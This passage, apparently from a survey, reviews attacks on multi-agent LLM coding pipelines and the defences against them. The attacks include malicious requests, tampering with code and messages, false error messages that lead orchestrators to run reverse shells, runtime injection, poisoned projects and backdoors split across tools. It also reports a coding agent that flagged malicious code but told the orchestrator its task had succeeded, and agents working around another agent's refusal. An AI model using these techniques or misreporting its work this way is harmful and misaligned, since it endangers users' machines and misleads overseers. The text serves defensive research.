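Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers of advanced models strengthen their safeguards. But the weaker models were not safer in any useful sense, because they complied with the malicious requests and then wrote bad code. A developer could lower a strong model's success rate by training it to refuse these requests, and the table gives no evidence that greater capability makes this training harder.

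### The defence and its uneven effect

Adv-IMBIA is a set of written rules that tell the agents not to write software that sends private information to outsiders, contacts addresses unrelated to the task, shows unrelated adverts, copies itself, inserts malicious code into other files, or deletes files after encrypting them or locking the screen. If agents find such code, they must point it out and remove or neutralise it, or else stop working.

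Where the text of the rules, *d*, goes depends on who is attacking. If the user is malicious, the operator adds *d* to the agents' standing instructions. This turns *A* into a protected set of agents, *A\**, which produces the software *A\**(*b* + *m*). If the agents are malicious, *d* goes into the user's request, and the result is *A′*(*b* + *d*).

Wang and colleagues write that the defence reduced ChatDev's success rate with a malicious user "by 73%". The reject rate shows that they mean 73 percentage points rather than 73% of the original rate. It was 1.7% before the defence and rose "by 72%". A relative rise of 72% would bring it to only 2.9%, and nearly three-quarters of attempts would then have produced neither working malware nor a rejection. A rise of 72 points brings it to about 74%, which fits well with a remaining success rate of 20%.

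ChatDev produced about 446 malicious programs from the 480 malicious requests without the defence and about 96 with it. Even with the defence, about one request in five still produced working malicious software. The following table gives the same calculation for all six combinations, using the rounded rates.

| Case | Framework | Success before defence | Success after | Change in points | Malicious programs out of 480 |
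|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | ChatDev | 93% | 20% | −73 | 446 → 96 |
| Malicious user | MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | −40 | 216 → 24 |
| Malicious user | AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | −49 | 341 → 106 |
| Malicious agents | ChatDev | 71% | 26% | −45 | 341 → 125 |
| Malicious agents | MetaGPT | 84% | 77% | −7 | 403 → 370 |
| Malicious agents | AgentVerse | 45% | 3% | −42 | 216 → 14 |

On average, the defence works better against malicious users than against malicious agents, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the difference depends heavily on MetaGPT, where the rules barely helped against compromised agents. With the defence in place in AgentVerse, attacks succeeded only 3% of the time with malicious agents, compared with 22% with a malicious user.

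MetaGPT's good and poor results may have the same cause. If only the first agent reads the user's request, malicious instructions in the request are less likely to reach the later agents, but so are safety rules included with it. A compromised Engineer agent might never see those rules. This explanation is uncertain because MetaGPT's requirements document can repeat the original request, including the rules, so the Engineer may have received them and followed its own altered instructions anyway.

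For the malicious-user case, Wang and colleagues also tested which agents most need the rules, again with seven combinations. In MetaGPT, protecting the design agents worked best, as expected, since they read the request first. In ChatDev, protecting the coding and testing agents worked best, and the testing agents were the most important single group. In AgentVerse, protecting every agent worked best, but protecting only the coding and testing agents did nearly as well, and the coding agents were the most important single group. Wang and colleagues suggest concentrating on these agents when resources are short. A paragraph of rules is easy to add to every agent, so this advice matters more for expensive protections, such as human review or a second model that inspects each agent's work.

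The test also favoured the defence. The rules closely match the 12 behaviours in the attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence handles malicious code that the rules do not mention, such as a deliberate weakness disguised as an ordinary mistake. The attacker did not adapt to the rules either. Someone who knew them might word the covert task so that it appeared to comply.

Wang and colleagues report the quality of harmless software only without the defence, so an overcautious system could score well in their experiment and still refuse or damage legitimate work. Taken literally, the rule on private information requires that whatever users type be processed only on their own computer. This works for a desktop BMI calculator, but an online version with accounts and a history has to send each weight to a server. App builders mostly produce web applications, so they would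 need a rule that distinguishes the owner's server from an attacker's, which is much harder to state and check.

### One agent compared with several

Wang and colleagues show that three pipelines can produce malicious software. They did not give their 480 requests to a single model working alone, so their study does not show that dividing the work among agents makes this more likely.

Some of the added risk may come from turning a model into an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a finding, probably from the same experiments as *Breaking the Code*, that placing a model inside a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average. That finding compares a model alone with a single agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding more agents.

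In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with groups of agents on the same requests for 160 malicious functions, 20 from each of eight categories of malware. They varied the number of agents and how the agents communicated. The attacker was a malicious user, and none of the agents was compromised. GPT-4o completed 9.4% of the tasks as a single agent and between 14.4% and 42.5% in groups.

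The worst arrangement was a chain in which agents for design, coding, review and testing worked in a fixed order, each receiving the previous agent's output. This resembles the waterfall order of ChatDev and MetaGPT. The single agent refused 84.4% of the requests at the planning stage, while the chain refused only 8.1% at that stage and another 26.2% later. The chain and the single agent did about equally well on harmless programming tasks, so greater skill does not explain the difference. Hagag and colleagues think a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification once a design agent has processed it.

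In the chain, agents that saw only processed versions of the user's request were more likely to carry it out. This complicates the explanation for MetaGPT from Wang and colleagues, who argue that keeping the request away from later agents protects the system. Both effects could be real. If the malicious content disappears at the first hand-over, no agent builds it, but if it survives in neutral wording, later agents have less reason to refuse. Neither study measured how much of the malicious content survived.

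Hagag and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether agents become more cautious when they can see harmful material from earlier steps. Letting all the agents in a group read everything the others had done lowered the success rate from 20.6% to 15.0% when agents passed work freely among themselves, but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% when a central agent gave the orders. Groups were also not always more dangerous than a single agent, since some arrangements completed fewer harmful web-browsing tasks.

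The choice of model mattered more than any of this. The much newer GPT-5.4 completed none of the malicious coding tasks alone and at most 1.2% (2 of 160) in any group, which is evidence against a general rule that more advanced models are more vulnerable. On harmful desktop-control tasks, however, GPT-5.4 alone completed 11.4% and GPT-4o 4.5%. GPT-4o also completed only 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4, so its lower rate on the harmful ones may reflect inability rather than safety, as with the small Llama model.

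GPT-5.4's near-perfect score on the coding tasks does not show how it would respond to IMBIA. Those tasks were open requests for malicious functions, whereas IMBIA attaches a covert task to an ordinary application. In the malicious-agent case, the user asks for nothing harmful. The newest models in Wang and colleagues' table date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the attack on models released in 2026.

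## Tampering with code and messages between agents

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the malicious text entered through the user's request or the agents' instructions. An attacker can instead change the code or messages that agents pass to one another. Suppose the coder writes a clean BMI calculator, and an attacker adds malicious code to the file before the tester opens it. Every agent still works as its designers intended, but the finished program will be malicious unless a later agent notices the change. These attacks therefore test a common argument for pipelines, that later agents check the work of earlier ones.

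### Altered code

Bowers and colleagues tested three systems, assuming an attacker with full access to the coder's output. The first system has only a coder. The second adds a tester, which writes test cases and runs the code against them. The third also has a reviewer, which must approve the code before the tester receives it. Each system attempted HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems that each ask for a single function. The attacker inserted a malicious function either once or every time the coder produced new code. The function tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address.

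The table gives the results with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. An attack counted as successful if the inserted function was still in the final code or, in the system with a reviewer, if the reviewer approved the code in the last round. The model calls are totals for all 164 problems, averaged over three runs.

| System | Success, one-time tampering | Success, continued tampering | Calls, no attack | Calls, one-time | Calls, continued |
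|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.48% | 100% | 347 | 350 | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.42% | 6.71% | 529 | 847 | 1,153 |

The coder's figure is necessarily 100% because no agent comes after it. The tester gave almost no protection. The extra function did not interfere with the one the problem asked for, so all three systems solved 94% to 97% of the problems with or without tampering.

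With a tester, one-time tampering fails only if the code fails a test and the coder writes a new version. GPT-4.1-mini rarely needed a second try. Code Llama and Mistral, two older open models with seven billion parameters each, were safer only because they were worse at programming. They solved only a fifth to a third of the problems, and one-time tampering succeeded in 24% and 27% of cases. Bowers and colleagues state the opposite condition, that the code must fail its first test for the attack to succeed, but their figures fit the condition given here.

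The reviewer was instructed to check the code for correctness, not security. Even so, it approved the tampered code in only about 11 of the 164 problems under continued tampering. This took 1,153 model calls, or about seven per problem, compared with about two per problem for the coder and tester alone under the same attack. Adding the reviewer accounts for some of the extra calls, since it raises the total from 347 to 529 even without an attack. The rest probably come from repeated rejection and rewriting, so an operator who saw the number of calls double might suspect tampering.

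The 6.71% measures detection, not the delivery of clean software. After one-time tampering, a rejection leads the coder to write a clean version. Under continued tampering, the attacker alters every version, so the reviewer never sees a clean one, and a failed attack means only that the reviewer had not approved any version when the rounds ran out. A real pipeline would then have to deliver either rejected code or nothing. The systems still solved 95.53% of the problems in this condition, a figure that must include programs the reviewer had rejected.

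With the two small models, the reviewer rarely stopped continued tampering, which succeeded about 95% of the time. Bowers and colleagues then replaced the reviewer with a security agent, which checks the finished code only for security flaws and adds one call per problem. With GPT-4.1-mini, the security agent cut the success rate of the basic attack to 0% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean programs.

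Mistral also reached 0% as a security agent, although it had approved about 95% of the tampered code as a general reviewer. Telling the agent what to look for seems to have mattered more here than the model's ability. However, the comparison is not quite fair because the attack in this test also included the line that runs the inserted function, which may have made it easier to spot. Code Llama did poorly in both roles. As a security agent, it missed 63% of the attacks and flagged 27% of the clean programs.

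Misleading text in the code raised the success rate against the GPT-4.1-mini security agent to 71.95%. Any language model that reviews code may have this weakness to some degree, because the code is also text that can influence it.

Real projects would probably be harder to check than these short programs. A function that sends passwords away stands out in a program that otherwise contains one short function. Bowers and colleagues expect such code to be much harder for reviewers to spot among thousands of lines in many files.

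### Altered messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with less access. The attacker can read and change only the messages that reach one agent, and knows the task but not how the agents are organised or which models they use. The attacker's own language model reads each intercepted message and writes new instructions for the victim agent, adjusting them as the conversation develops. The victim then writes the malicious content itself, so the other agents receive it from an agent with a legitimate role.

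On programming tasks, the attacker had to get an extra function into the final program that reads the names of the files on the user's computer. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the attacker had to change the answer. All agents ran on GPT-4o. The table shows the range of success rates across two frameworks and two task sets of each kind.

| Who talks to whom | Programming tasks | Multiple-choice questions |
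|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | 95.2–98.5% | 77.4–93.1% |
| Tree: small groups report to a parent | 90.4–94.7% | 40.7–52.3% |
| Complete: everyone talks to everyone | 92.4–96.3% | 43.9–72.6% |
| Random: links change with each task | 73.1–82.6% | 40.8–61.2% |

Discussion helped protect against a wrong answer but did little against an added function. He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accept the function because it doesn't interfere with the task. Bowers and colleagues' tester failed for the same reason. In the complete and random structures, a separate judge model read the whole discussion and wrote the final answer. In the complete structure, that answer still included the function more than nine times out of ten.

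An attacker needs some way to reach these messages. He et al. consider agents on different servers that communicate over a network. When all the agents run inside one program, as in ChatDev, someone who can alter their messages can probably alter much else. An attacker can also tamper with messages indirectly through prompt injection, since an agent that reads a malicious web page may copy its contents into an otherwise genuine message.

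### Team structure and faulty agents

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, examines how a team's structure affects its resilience to a faulty agent. The researchers made one agent faulty either by rewriting its role description so that it would make subtle mistakes, or by leaving the agent unchanged and inserting errors into a chosen share of its messages. By default, the second method altered a fifth of the lines in every message. The researchers measured how many tasks the team still got right, so the experiment is about broken software rather than malicious software.

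Huang and colleagues compared three team structures, with two systems for each. In a linear team, work passes in one direction from agent to agent. In a flat team, all agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, several agents discuss the work and a higher-level agent gathers the results. Averaged over programming, mathematics, translation and text grading, the hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points out of 100, the flat teams 10.5 and the linear teams 23.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller loss to the higher-level agent, which sees several attempts at the same task and can discard a bad one.

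Programming had the largest loss of the four tasks, 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation. The average over all tasks is therefore a poor guide to the effect on software. The next table gives only the programming results, for GPT-3.5 with errors inserted into the messages of the agent that writes the code.

| System | Structure | Solved, no errors | Solved, faulty agent | Loss in points |
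|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

The hierarchical system AgentVerse lost exactly as many points as the linear system MetaGPT, and the flat teams lost about as many as the linear ones. Only MAD, a hierarchical system in which two agents debate and a third decides, lost clearly fewer. Two systems per structure are too few to separate the effect of structure from other differences between the systems. In a further test with a Llama model, the hierarchical teams again lost the least, but the order of the other two structures depended on how Huang and colleagues introduced the errors.

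The kind of error made a large difference. Self-collaboration runs its code through an outside program that reports code that will not run, and syntax errors barely lowered the share of problems it solved (from 76.2% to 75.6%). Errors in the code's logic, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, lowered it to 40.9%. More errors did not always do more damage. When Huang and colleagues altered only a fifth of the messages, raising the share of faulty lines from 40% to 60% barely changed the average score, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. A few systems even improved on some tasks, because an obvious mistake prompted a second look that also uncovered an older one.

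Huang and colleagues had Camel build the game Snake to see how subtle errors affect a whole program. With a faulty agent, the game started normally, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow key could send it upwards. A player would notice these errors at once, but the owner of a BMI calculator might never notice one in a rarely used conversion from pounds.

Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4o did not make the teams safer. In linear teams, the loss caused by rewritten instructions rose from 17 points to 37. GPT-3.5 often lost track of its instruction to make mistakes, or made none because it also had to hide them, while GPT-4o followed the instruction well.

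### One planted error in six frameworks

Huang and colleagues added errors throughout the work, whereas Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted only one. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. They excluded agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

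In five of the six frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Camel), every agent had adopted the error by the end. In LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. The teams had three or four agents, and several included a reviewer or quality-assurance role. In MetaGPT and LangChain, where the agents work in a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a central agent directs the others, it spread to all of them at once after the central agent accepted it. In AutoGen and Camel, where all agents read a shared conversation, it reached every agent within three steps.

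Xie and colleagues describe this spread with a model resembling those used for epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*, *β* the probability that a message from an agent that holds it passes it on, and *δ* the probability that an agent drops it again. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *i* reads the messages of agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

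The first part covers agents that already held the error and keep it, and the second covers agents that adopt it from at least one of the messages they read. In a test with five fully connected agents and a meaningless code word, the best-fitting value of *β* was 0.37. This means an agent that reads the code word from one other agent has a 37% chance of repeating it. If it reads the word from four agents, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. An error is therefore more likely to spread when several agents repeat it, even if they all got it from the same source.

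Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this equation. An error should grow in its early stages if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, where *A* is the table of all the *a*ᵢⱼ and *ρ*(*A*) is its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, *ρ*(*A*) measures how strongly messages feed back to the agents that sent them. In a one-way chain nothing feeds back, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the warning never appears, however large *β* is. Yet the error reached 89% and 100% of the agents in the two chains. It could spread there without multiplying, because each agent only had to pass it to the next. The full equation handles chains well, but the warning sign does not work for pipelines that run in a strict waterfall order. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a guarantee.

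Hierarchies seem to limit the spread of a worker's errors but not a leader's. In the centralised frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached 16% of the agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The limited spread from workers agrees with the results for hierarchical teams, in which the faulty agent was a worker. When Huang and colleagues made a second agent in AgentVerse faulty during mathematics tasks, a faulty planner did more damage than a faulty critic.

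Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the early design agents to be poor targets. An attacker who only wants the result to be wrong can corrupt the plan, but one who wants to hide a malicious function benefits from adding it late, because it then has fewer steps to survive.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as work proceeds. As evidence, they report that a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, and one at step 6 after 3.9. But this counts the work done before the correction, which grows with time almost by definition. It shows that a late correction requires fixing more work, not that the agents resist it more.

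In a second experiment, an attacker inserted one false claim through an ordinary message and succeeded if the claim affected the final result. The attack seldom worked when the claim was stated plainly, although it succeeded in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics tasks. When the claim was presented as an official requirement or a security notice, the attack succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same centralised structure as CrewAI, but its success rate was close to 100%, so details of a framework beyond its structure must matter too. Only one of the three sets of tasks involved programming, for data analysis, and none asked for a complete application.

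### Do reviewers and group discussion stop errors?

The experiments seem to disagree about whether checking works. A reviewer stopped most tampering in the study by Bowers and colleagues, but the error in Xie and colleagues' study passed through teams with reviewers. Huang and colleagues also found that checking works. They added two remedies to Self-collaboration: an instruction that each agent should challenge what it receives, and an extra agent, the Inspector, that reads and corrects every message. With a faulty coder, the system solved 43.3% of the programming problems without the remedies and 75.0% with both, which recovered 96.4% of the loss caused by the faulty coder.

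| Study | What someone changed | What a checking agent had to notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues | The code | An unrelated function that sends passwords away | A GPT-4.1-mini reviewer missed 1–7%; small models missed about 95% under continued tampering |
| He and colleagues | Messages to one agent | An added function with a harmless-sounding purpose | The function reached 73–98.5% of final programs |
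| Huang and colleagues | One agent's instructions or messages | Code that does not do what the task asks | Extra checks recovered 93–96% of the loss in one system |
| Xie and colleagues | One agent's instructions | A plausible but outdated claim about a data source | 89–100% of agents adopted it |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the checking agent could see. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the task description gave every agent a standard to compare the code with. Bowers and colleagues' reviewer could tell without outside knowledge that a function for sending passwords did not belong in a short exercise. But a reviewer could not tell from the conversation that a notice about a data source was out of date. It would have had to look this up, because agents with the same information cannot discover it through more discussion.

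An innocent-looking added function falls between these cases. The evidence of tampering is in the code, but the code does its job, so an agent that checks only whether the task is complete has no reason to flag it. The general reviewer in the study by Bowers and colleagues did flag the added function, perhaps because it was so crude. The attacker in the study by He and colleagues could also rewrite the attack instructions while watching the team respond, which makes such an attacker harder to stop than one who inserts the same function every time.

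The studies also used different models. Bowers and colleagues' results with 7-billion-parameter models show that a reviewer can be too weak to help. Weakness doesn't explain He and colleagues' results, because their agents ran on GPT-4o. Neither study used a model from 2026. None of these studies gave the same planted change to the same reviewers in different team structures, which would be the direct way to settle the question.

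Finally, checks differ in whether they can block anything. Xie and colleagues built a defence that intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed facts. It sends back claims that contradict the record. It either verifies unsupported claims or passes them on with a warning, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be. On average, the defence kept the error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs. When they kept the detection but removed the ability to block or send back messages, the figure fell to 3%, compared with 2% with no defence. Asking each agent to reread its own message before sending it kept the error out in 32% of runs.

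However, blocking uses many tokens (the word fragments that models process). The defence used from about 21,000 tokens for each usable clean result to 58,000 at its strictest setting. Blocking can also stop useful work. AGrail, an existing safeguard that Xie and colleagues adapted to screen whole messages, kept the error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs ended in a result that was both clean and usable.

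### Separating information from permission

A defence that rejects a whole message also discards any true and useful information in it. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ESC-CR (Executable Semantic Commitments with Clean-Room Recovery). This method lets a message inform the coder but never lets it expand what the finished program is permitted to do.

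In their example, a planner sends a coder the specification of an interface. An attacker keeps the specification and adds an instruction to send the result to an outside address. For the BMI calculator, the message might correctly give the function's name and say that it takes kilograms and metres, then tell the coder to send each result to an outside server. A coder that follows the whole message writes a working calculator that leaks its results. Without the message, the coder lacks the name and the units, so its function may not fit the rest of the program. ESC-CR handles the message in three stages.

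1. **Commitment.** The system first writes down what the program must do and may do. It uses the user's task *x*, the platform's own records *E* and the operator's policy *P*, but not the planner's message: *C* = Build(*x*, *E*, *P*) = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *S*). *R* holds the functional requirements, *A* the permitted effects, *D* the explicit prohibitions and *S* the scope. An effect is something the program does to the world outside it, such as writing a file or contacting a server. The calculator's commitment might allow it to write to one history file and to make no network connections. Because the message plays no part in this stage, nothing in it can add a permission.

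2. **Release check.** The coder reads the task and the whole message, including the attacker's addition, and writes a program *y*. A checker that is not a language model then works out the program's effects, Γ(*y*). The system releases the program only if it passes its functional tests and every effect in Γ(*y*) belongs to Auth(*C*), the effects in *A* that fall within the scope *S* and that *D* does not prohibit. An effect that the checker cannot identify counts as forbidden. The calculator that contacts the stranger's server fails here, however convincing the message was.

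3. **Clean regeneration.** The system marks the message, the rejected program and any recorded material derived from them as tainted. It splits the message into separate claims and compares each with the platform's records. The function name and the units match, so they go into a new brief in the records' own wording. The instruction about the server has no support and drops out. The coder starts again from the task, the commitment, the new brief and a short category for the rejection, without seeing the old message or code. The new program faces the same release check. If no attempt passes within a set limit, the system releases nothing.

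Xu and colleagues tested the method on three small open models with three to nine billion parameters, allowing two attempts per problem. The results support starting afresh. When the coder tried again with the attacked message and the rejected program still in its context, it produced a correct and clean program for at most 8.5% of the problems, and often for none. On HumanEval with Qwen3.5-9B and a single planner, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 82.9% for ESC-CR.

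In that case, giving the coder only the original task, without the planner's message, did slightly better, reaching 85.4%. This simpler remedy also beat ESC-CR for both Qwen models throughout the ordinary programming tasks, while Mistral-7B did better with ESC-CR in every comparison. When the coder doesn't need the planner's message, discarding it is often the simplest course.

The method is useful for tasks that lack a necessary detail unless the planner supplies it. On these tasks, ESC-CR produced correct and clean programs for 63.0% of the problems with Qwen3.5-9B and one planner, compared with 18.5% when the system discarded the planner's message. The gain was much smaller for Mistral-7B, at 2 to 6 percentage points. In these tests the platform's records always contained the missing detail, so the message was useful mainly for pointing out which entries mattered. If a planner worked out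 something new that no record contained, the method would remove it along with the attacker's instruction.

In a separate test of tool-using agents on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded in none of 2,240 runs with ESC-CR and in 2,239 without a defence. The agents with ESC-CR completed 1,607 of the attacked tasks correctly and safely. The comparison probably overstates ESC-CR's benefit. Without any attack, the undefended agents completed only 9 of 120 tasks, while those with ESC-CR completed 88. A defence should not normally improve performance on harmless tasks this much, so the undefended agents may have been badly set up.

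Let Γ*(*y*) be everything the program might actually do when it runs, and Safe(*P*) everything the policy allows. The release check guarantees that a released program does only things in Safe(*P*) under three conditions. The checker must not miss any effect (Γ*(*y*) ⊆ Γ(*y*)), the commitment must not permit anything the policy forbids (Auth(*C*) ⊆ Safe(*P*)), and the attacker must be unable to change the task, the records, the policy or the checker.

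Catching every effect is hard, because programs can disguise what they do. Xu and colleagues' checker found all 5,000 attacks in a test set they built and raised no alarm on 500 harmless programs. An earlier version, which looked for suspicious words, found only 40 of the attacks. But when the system used Mistral-7B, it released one program out of 500 with an unauthorised effect in each of two test conditions, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the checker can recognise every possible effect.

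Unlike Adv-IMBIA's rules, the method can also distinguish the owner's server from an attacker's, because a commitment can permit one address and no other. It would not help if the attacker misused a permitted effect, for example by storing the weights where every visitor could read them. It also would not catch an ordinary flaw that the functional tests don't cover.

For an app builder, much of the difficulty would be in writing the commitment. The benchmark problems come with precise requirements and tests, but a user who types "build a BMI calculator" supplies no list of permitted addresses, so the service would have to infer one or ask. ESC-CR also treats the user's task as trusted, so if the user asks for spyware, only the operator's policy could block it.

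## Attacks that run code during the build

Code that runs during the build can harm the machine or account where the agents work, before anyone uses the finished software. A function hidden in a BMI calculator, by contrast, does its harm once somebody uses the calculator.

### Why a pipeline has to run code

An agent can review code by reading it, as ChatDev's reviewer does, but reading is a poor way to find out whether a program works. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes software development as a loop in which a developer or agent revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E* accepts it. The loop ends when *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass, where *R* is the list of requirements and *M* is the set of assumptions about the environment where *P* will run. If *E* is a test suite, every round executes *P*, and the developer or agent uses the error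 messages to guide the next revision. MetaGPT's Engineer and ChatDev's tester both depend on this kind of feedback.

Testing an online BMI calculator may mean installing packages, starting a web server and creating a database. The code that does this runs with the permissions of the agent's environment, so it can read the project's files and often other files on the same machine, including any stored passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to an outside service). It usually has a network connection, because packages come from the internet. If the same environment also publishes the calculator, it holds credentials for the hosting account, which hostile code could use to change or delete the live site.

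### False error messages and trust between agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that a web page or file can lead a group of agents to run an attacker's code, even when the user is innocent and the attacker controls none of the agents. The user asks the system to open the page, whose text imitates an error message and recommends a step that would run the code. The agent that opened the page passes this message to the orchestrator, which decides which agent acts next. The orchestrator treats the message as an ordinary status report and tells another agent to carry out the step. In most tests, the code opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine.

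They tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, CrewAI with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT. For MetaGPT, they used the Data Interpreter, which analyses data by writing and running code, rather than the software-company pipeline. The table shows how often a web page led each system to run the code. Each figure is based on roughly 60 runs.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
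|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues give averages of 45% to 64% for the five systems. The figures in the table average 49% to 77%, mostly because the paper appears to have switched AutoGen's average for web pages with its average for local files. Results also depended on where the message came from. MetaGPT ran the code in at most 8% of runs when the same kind of message came from a local file.

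The models' safety training did not prevent the attack. When a user openly asked for a reverse shell, systems running on GPT-4o never opened one and refused in 72% of runs. Three older styles of prompt injection also failed almost every time. The false error message worked because the orchestrator trusted what the other agents reported. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded. The orchestrator then had the code run. In an AutoGen run, the coder refused to write the malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version and labelled it dangerous, and the code executor ran it.

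These cases are good evidence that one agent's refusal does not protect the whole group. Triedman and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same tools, so the cases do not show that a group is easier to attack than one agent. The models tested also date from 2024.

### False advice from running software

A closely related attack needs only one agent. In *CARI* (Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection), Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repair a failing test in a to-do-list application whose server the attacker controlled. When the agent ran the test, the server returned an error with false advice on how to fix it. The boundary in the name is between the server's owner and the agent's owner. The server has good reason to report its own errors, but it has no authority over the files and passwords on the agent's machine. A BMI calculator would be exposed in the same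 way if it used an outside sign-in service and an attacker took over that service.

Fu and colleagues tried ten attacks on five models, using versions of the application in four programming languages. In mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 runs (94.8%). The attacks succeeded less often in commercial harnesses. On the Python version, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code.

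The averages combine minor and serious harm. The attacks always succeeded in making the agent reveal the machine's IP address and in making it delete the record of what it had done. The agent sent a dummy API key to the attacker in 13 of 15 runs on Codex and 8 of 15 on Claude Code. Both products blocked every attempt to loosen file permissions or add a login key for the attacker. When Fu and colleagues reworded these two attacks in vaguer, more technical-sounding language, the attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of runs, so at least part of the protection depended on wording.

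Where the agent encountered the advice also made a large difference. Fu and colleagues put identical text in a help document, in a log file and in the server's reply to the agent's own action. The success rates were 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3%, respectively, for GPT-5.4-mini, and 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this difference may arise because advice written for an error message looks out of place in a document. Even so, a pipeline cannot ignore error messages, because it needs them to repair its code.

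*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), by contrast, found that every coding agent tested resisted the one attack that arrived through a program's output, although most missed unsafe package sources and versions listed in project files. One attack is weak evidence of general resistance, especially since Fu and colleagues were able to make failed attacks succeed by rewording them.

One of the ten attacks was designed only to waste resources. It used false advice to get the agent to repeat a test up to 100 times. When the attack succeeded, the agent used between 491 and 4,755 times as many tokens as it did on the normal task. The research harness had no limit on steps, whereas a service with a spending cap would stop the loop sooner.

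### Poisoned projects

An attacker can also hide instructions or code in a project that the agent is asked to work on. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) compared how often such attacks succeeded when users made different requests. With malicious content in a test file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs on Codex with GPT-5.4 when the user asked the agent to run the tests, but in only 5.0% when the user asked it to fix a bug. The rates for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 were 12.5% and 2.6%. A pipeline that tests its own work runs tests without being asked, so the higher figures are probably more relevant. The harness mattered too, since the success rate for GPT-5.4 when asked to run the tests was only 11.8% on OpenCode, another coding agent.

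Newer models are still vulnerable. *Trojan Horse* (2026) tested poisoned projects on GPT-5.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and some attacks succeeded against each.

The harness itself may contain flaws that attackers can exploit whatever the model decides. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a since-repaired flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project steal API keys before the user confirmed that the project was trustworthy. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, participants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and the coding assistant Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only made a model misbehave and attacks that needed the product's unsafe modes.

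### Backdoors divided among tools

In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) divided a malicious program among the tools of several agents. Each tool does its normal job but also returns an encrypted fragment, which is stored in the memory of the agent that used it. No agent holds the whole program. The backdoor works only if the fragment carrying the stolen data is present and every supporting fragment appears exactly once. After the agents finish, the attacker collects the fragments from their memories, puts them together and runs the result.

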